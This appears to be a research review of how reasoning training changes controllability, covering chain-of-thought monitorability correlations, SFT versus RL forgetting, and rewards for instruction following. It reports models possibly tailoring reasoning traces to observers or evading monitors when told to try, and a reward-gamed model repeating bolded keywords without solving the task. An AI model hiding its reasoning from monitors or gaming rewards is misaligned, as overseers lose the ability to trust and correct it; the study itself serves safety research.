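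ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

A value of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, and −1 means that they are reversed.

On the physics test, models that complied better with the six instructions to add or restyle text tended to be easier to monitor (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74). Models that complied better with the two instructions to leave something out tended to be harder to monitor (−0.55 for omitting a word and −0.37 for avoiding the first person). The correlations split the same way but were weaker on science questions with answer hints (0.01 to 0.43 for the first group, −0.35 and −0.13 for the second). But on a test of moral judgements, all eight correlations were positive.

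These results cover only 12 models and don't support a general rule. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.59 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and neither of the negative physics correlations is that strong. Pairing each of eight instructions with each of six tests also gives 48 correlations, and two or three would pass that threshold by chance if nothing were related. Half of the models come from two families, Qwen and DeepSeek, so they are not 12 independent cases.

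The physics scores are also close together, ranging from 0.87 to 0.96. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score, with an uncertainty of 0.08, which is nearly as large as the entire range. Small errors could therefore change the ranking.

The word-omission result depends heavily on four models that scored zero for leaving out a word and between 0.94 and 0.96 on physics. Two of them belong to the families that tend to discuss their instructions in the trace. That habit would make a model both fail the omission test and be easy to monitor, without either result causing the other.

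### Two readings of low trace compliance

Low trace compliance can seem reassuring for monitoring, which is most valuable if a model's reasoning stays informative even when the model has evidence that someone is reading it. A model that cannot avoid a word or change its style in its reasoning on request seems unlikely to be able to tailor that reasoning to an observer.

But the low scores may partly be an artefact of the tests, because much of the failure comes from habitual opening words. A model can misstate or omit something later without changing its usual opening, so a low score may understate how much control it has. Van Deventer and colleagues add that avoiding a word differs from concealing a reason, and that none of their tests measured deliberate evasion.

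The artefact explanation is well supported for instructions to add or restyle text, but less so for instructions to leave something out. A model can also comply often and still be monitorable. GLM-5.2 avoided the first person in 81% of traces and a given word in 57%, yet scored 0.94 on the physics test.

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is less reassuring. Its trace compliance rose to 60.9%, from 16.1% in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast. The model card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability between the two models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, explains that this means the traces contain less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. OpenAI says its evidence that such models could evade monitors comes largely from tests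 in which they were told to try.

Astra also differs from its predecessor in architecture. According to Forkast, it uses recurrent depth, which makes its traces much less legible. Korbak and colleagues warned about a similar kind of change in 2025. The new architecture could have lowered monitorability even if the model had not gained more control over its trace.

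## Why does reasoning training change controllability, and can training restore it?

Reasoning training seems to reduce controllability mostly because of what it leaves out and because it makes a model imitate text that it would not have written itself. Writing a long trace matters less. In one experiment, fine-tuning on mathematics lowered a model's IFEval score from 69.2% to about 42%, whether or not the examples contained long traces, while the score was 70.0% after reinforcement learning on the same problems. Rewarding a model for following instructions can restore its instruction-following and often raises it above the starting level, but can also make its answers worse.

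### Five explanations

Researchers have offered several explanations for why reasoning training changes how a model responds to control. These explanations lead to different predictions, so experiments can tell some of them apart.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Rewards check only the final answer, so nothing protects other behaviour | Adding a reward for a behaviour restores it |
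| A long trace separates the instruction from the answer | The same model obeys less with thinking on, and repeating the instruction helps |
| Training moves the model away from its chat-tuned behaviour | Damage grows with behavioural drift, and methods that limit drift do less damage |
| The trace rebuilds a state that an intervention disturbed | Steering works worse when the model still has its undisturbed trace to read |
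| The model never had enough safety or instruction data | A little of that data repairs it, and fully trained models show no deficit |

The explanations overlap. DeepSeek's distilled models were trained without reinforcement learning, so the reward explanation cannot apply to them directly. But their supervised data may also have left out what a reward for correct answers doesn't measure.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

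Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a model is trained on a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cause. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval. Because a poor learning rate can cause forgetting by itself, they tried dozens of settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

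Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left scores on the old tasks nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with considerable losses on the old ones, and the difference between the two methods was greatest for mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of the loss of old abilities was KL(original‖new), averaged over prompts from the new task. This version of the divergence weights each output by how often the original model produced it, so it is large when the new model has become much less likely to produce outputs the original often produced. A developer can measure it during training without testing every old ability.

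The most detailed test of the link between divergence and forgetting used a small image classifier. Shown a handwritten digit, it had to name any even digit if the one shown was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

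Many different sets of answers were perfect for the classifier, so Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which one was closest to the original model. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The damage therefore depends on how far the target behaviour is from what the model already does, not on whether the training is supervised.

Reinforcement learning usually finds a nearby target because it is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from text it has just written. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly half of the time, correctly in its usual wording 40% of the time, and correctly in an unusual wording 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct wordings. If it removes the wrong answers and keeps the proportions, the two wordings end up at 80% and 20%. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher that always uses the unusual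 wording pushes that wording to 100%. Both models are now always right, but their divergences KL(new‖original) differ:

- Reinforcement learning: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69
- Supervised fine-tuning: 1 × ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. One condition is that any blend of two achievable models is also achievable, which may not hold for a real network. The proof also concerns KL(new‖original), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(original‖new), though both predicted forgetting well in the image task (93% and 96%).

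Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it lowers the probability of wrong answers. To see which difference mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues tried two intermediate methods on the chemistry questions and found that the model kept its old abilities because it learned from its own text. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved those abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning did. Adding wrong answers from another model to supervised training did not help much.

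### Replies to the drift account

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The supervised models learned from correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the table, the gain is the improvement on the new task and the loss is the average fall on other tests, both in percentage points.

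| Model and new task | Supervised, gain / loss | Reinforcement learning, gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, number puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction following | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
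| Qwen2.5-7B, number puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Two of the other tests measure safety, so the losses are relevant to refusal as well as to general ability. After supervised training on number puzzles, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, which measures chat quality by comparing a model's replies with GPT-4's, fell from 41.6% to zero. After reinforcement learning, it was 42.0%.

Many developers add a penalty for drift to reinforcement learning, but removing it made little difference in most of these experiments. Fine-tuning a model on answers it had written before training began was not enough to prevent forgetting. But supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This takes less compute than full reinforcement learning, which needs new text at every step.

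Drift predicted forgetting less well here, with a correlation of 0.52. Some of the scatter comes from pooling different tasks, since the divergences were far larger on number puzzles than on general knowledge. But even within a single task, more drift sometimes came with less forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B drifted by 39.3 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks when it learned general knowledge from its own earlier answers, but drifted by 48.4 and lost 28.9 points when it learned from the larger model's answers. In a simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting once the new behaviour was far enough from the old.

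Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report that a model drifted further under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning but forgot less. They suggest that forgetting depends on whether training preserves the model's circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task. The model kept about 68% of the attention heads in the original circuit after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning.

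This is weaker evidence against *RL's Razor* than it seems. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured drift on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, which had already moved away from the original. Their study covers only one 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions.

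*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) helps explain why the choice of data matters so much for supervised training. It analyses a simplified theoretical model whose output is a mixture of old and new behaviour. In this model, supervised training on only new examples reduces the old behaviour's share of the output to zero. If some examples show the old behaviour, its share settles at their share of the training data, so 10% old examples preserve a 10% share. Real models generalise across prompts, which may be why a few dozen safety examples can protect refusals much better than this result implies.

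According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised training strengthens only the strategies in the examples, while reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works. The match between teacher and student also affects how much the student forgets. Training on traces from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, although the Gemma model was already chat-tuned and so had more to lose.

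*CapTrack* (2026) replaced legal training data with a broad collection of instructions and preferences and found no consistent reduction in forgetting. The broad data made models slightly worse at following instructions but better at keeping to output formats. Yu and colleagues list other remedies that act on the training itself: penalties on drift, limits on how far each update can go, and having the model rewrite the examples in its own words. When Xie and colleagues rewrote safety data in this way, s1.1-7B kept much more of its reasoning ability.

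The order of training may also matter. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights much more than reinforcement learning does, and suggests that these changes can overwrite what the model learned through reinforcement learning. That would favour the usual order, with supervised training first. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of weight changes predicted forgetting poorly.

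### The same mathematics problems by two routes

These experiments mostly concern forgetting in general. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) directly compared the two ways of training a reasoning model. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. Two learned from correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, one from solutions written with thinking on and the other from solutions written with thinking off. The third was trained with reinforcement learning, without example solutions.

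| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | Average mathematics score (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 69.2 |
| Supervised, solutions with thinking | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| Supervised, solutions without thinking | 32.3 | 41.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 70.0 |

The third row provides a comparison missing from most studies of distilled models. The version trained on solutions without thinking lost as much on IFEval as the version trained on long traces. It gained only 4.6 points in mathematics, so the drop in instruction following was not a result of better reasoning, and fine-tuning on another model's mathematics was enough to cause it.

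The reinforcement-learning model's results show that better reasoning need not reduce obedience either. It had the highest mathematics score and the highest IFEval score. On IFEval prompts, its divergence from the base model was 0.019, compared with 0.283 for the version trained on solutions without thinking. Huan and colleagues also looked at which words training had made more likely. For a resignation email, reinforcement learning had noticeably changed the ranking of 14 tokens, while supervised fine-tuning had changed 158, including "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a mathematics trace.

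Some of the supervised models' losses may come from how their answers were formatted. On a test of whether models recognise invented content, the score fell from 35.7% to about 3%, which looks more like the result of unreadable answers than of lost knowledge. The experiment also started from a base model, so it does not show what happens to refusals or other behaviour learned in chat tuning.

Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with instructions on MathIF, though by less than supervised training on reasoning traces did. On MathIF prompts, the model's learned way of solving a problem conflicts most directly with the instruction.

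### Does drift predict the side effects?

Drift shows roughly how much a model has changed, but not which behaviours have got worse. In the audit by Kini and colleagues, the supervised models drifted furthest but were not the ones that stereotyped more, so drift doesn't explain all the damage.

The audit is only an indirect test of *RL's Razor*, because it measured drift on the test prompts, not on the mathematics prompts used in training. Shenfeld and colleagues also predict an average over several abilities, and that average can stay level even if one rare behaviour disappears.

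Some of these losses may come from what the reward leaves out. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while declining to answer scores 0. Training on such a reward favours guessing, and the reinforcement-learning models in the audit declined fewer questions about events that happened after they were trained. The distilled models declined even fewer without any reinforcement learning of their own, so this reward cannot be the only cause, although they may have learned to guess from their teacher.

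### Rewards for following instructions

If obedience falls because nothing rewards it, rewarding it should bring it back. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested this with constraints that a program can check. They took ordinary prompts, attached up to six constraints to each, and trained the model with reinforcement learning on a weighted sum:

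reward = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is 1 if the answer satisfies constraint i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is that constraint's weight. The training used the 25 constraint types from IFEval and 29 new ones. IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues also introduced, tests constraint types that are not in either set.

The next table shows the results for Tülu 3, a chat-tuned model with 8 billion parameters.

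| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Rewards for constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| Rewards for constraints and quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 | not reported | not reported |

Training with rewards for following constraints greatly improved compliance, even with unfamiliar constraints, and barely affected arithmetic performance. The main drawback was lower general reply quality, as measured by AlpacaEval. In one extreme case, the trained model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices, using certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. It wrote the keywords in bold over and over and never addressed the pricing problem.

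To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that scores the quality of the whole reply. If an answer satisfied some constraints, they added 1 to its reward when its quality score was above a threshold and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but kept only 4.5 points of the 19-point gain on IFBench. The mixed run lasted 1,100 steps, while a typical run took about 2,000, so longer training might have recovered more.

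The same rewards also work on models that reason before they answer. Pyatkin and colleagues trained three base models with a template that prompts for reasoning first. For comparison, they trained chat-tuned models from the same families with the same kind of reward.

| Family | IFEval, reasoning from base / chat-tuned | IFBench, reasoning from base / chat-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 88.2 / 92.2 | 54.1 / 44.6 |
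| Qwen2.5 | 87.8 / 89.1 | 53.7 / 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 / 74.5 | 46.6 / 44.6 |

The reasoning versions did slightly worse on familiar constraints and better on unfamiliar ones, which is evidence against the idea that a reasoning trace inevitably weakens instruction-following. However, they could write up to 10,240 tokens, compared with 2,048 in the standard setup, and the higher limit may explain some of their advantage. They were also poor general assistants. The Qwen version, which had no other training after the base model, scored only 15.3% on GSM8K.

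Rewards can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows. *VerIF* (2025) checked whether DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen ever follows the instructions it usually breaks. When the model had 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt instead of one, the share of prompts with at least one fully compliant answer was over 20 percentage points higher. The ability is therefore often present but unreliable. It is hard to tell from this test how unreliable it is, because a model that complies with a prompt only 5% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts (1 − 0.95⁶⁴).

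In 2026, Yakovleva and colleagues used rewards to train Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about its reasoning trace. Compliance rose overall but stayed at zero for JSON, presumably because the model never produced it on its own and so was never rewarded for it.

### What happens at each stage of training

Among the complete models that developers have reported on, OLMo 3 Think shows these effects most clearly. The 32-billion-parameter model became much better at following instructions in its last training stage, which used reinforcement learning that rewarded instruction following as well as mathematics and code. Ettinger and colleagues report that the extra training between versions 3.0 and 3.1 alone added about 4 points on IFEval and 20 on IFBench, and that mathematics scores rose too.

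Qwen3 shows a small trade-off between instruction following and performance in mathematics and programming. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, training of the largest models ended with general reinforcement learning, which used three kinds of reward. Fixed rules checked whether replies followed instructions and formats, one model compared answers with a reference, and another scored replies by human preference. This stage improved instruction following but lowered scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. OLMo's last stage continued to reward mathematics and code heavily, which may be why it avoided this drop.

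DeepSeek-R1 followed a similar course, since it obeyed instructions far better than R1-Zero once DeepSeek had added broader data and rewards.

How well a distilled model follows instructions depends on more than how well its teacher does. In the Qwen Team's tests, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 72.5% on IFEval, about 11 points below its teacher, R1. Qwen3-14B, also distilled and less than half the size, scored 85.4% with thinking on. The Qwen3 students learned from examples with thinking on and off, then from text they generated themselves, while DeepSeek's students learned only from fixed samples. Either the broader examples or the training on self-generated text could account for the difference.

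Scores from successive stages can also mislead if training changes the form of the answers. While developing the OLMo 3 base model, Ettinger and colleagues tried adding chat data with special formatting tokens. The GSM8K score fell from 49.43% to zero, mainly because the model wrote the tokens in its answers and the scoring program could not read those answers. When they used the same template in ordinary text, the score was 46.02%.

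### Which explanation fits which effect

Missing data and incomplete rewards explain most of the evidence on instructions about the answer. They fit the low scores of models trained only on mathematics, the recovery when developers reward instruction following, and the lack of a broad deficit in recent models. Drift would explain why supervised training on another model's text does more damage than reinforcement learning.

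The distance between instruction and answer has a smaller effect. Senthil Kumar found that, with the same Qwen3 weights, thinking lowered the share of individual constraints satisfied by only 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Repeating a constraint after the trace improves compliance, but its effects go beyond shortening that distance. Fu and colleagues found that it lowered the mathematics score of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model trained directly with reinforcement learning, from 51.90% to 30.00%. The reminder may have led the model away from the solution it had just reached.

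Models probably ignore instructions about the trace because training does not reward the trace's form and because they learn fixed openings. Distance from the instruction cannot explain this, since many traces break the instruction with their first word. The failure with JSON shows that adding a reward is not always enough, because the model may first need examples of the behaviour.

The loss of refusals needs at least two explanations. DeepSeek's distilled models may have had too little safety data from the start. But the s1.1 models began as finished chat models, so they forgot refusals they had already learned. Training s1.1-7B on fifty safety examples restored most of them, which is evidence that data played a role. Reasoning had a separate effect. The model was already inclined to comply before its reasoning trace began, and the justifications in the trace made compliance more likely.

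The idea that a reasoning trace rebuilds a disturbed state applies mainly to steering. In the distilled Llama, the original trace counteracted steering when it was left in place, but a trace written under steering reinforced the steering effect. The idea therefore covers cases where the model still has undisturbed text to draw on. It does not explain why a steering vector that reduced bias in a chat-tuned Llama had no consistent effect in the distilled one. Poorly calibrated steering strength is at least as likely a cause there.

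One experiment could separate the two leading explanations for why supervised reasoning training reduces controllability, which are missing data and drift. Researchers would train four copies of one chat-tuned model on the same mathematics problems, varying whether the solutions are in the model's own words or a teacher's and whether instruction and safety examples are added. If missing data is the main cause, the added examples should prevent most of the damage with either wording. If drift is the main cause, the model's own wording should prevent most of it even without the added examples.
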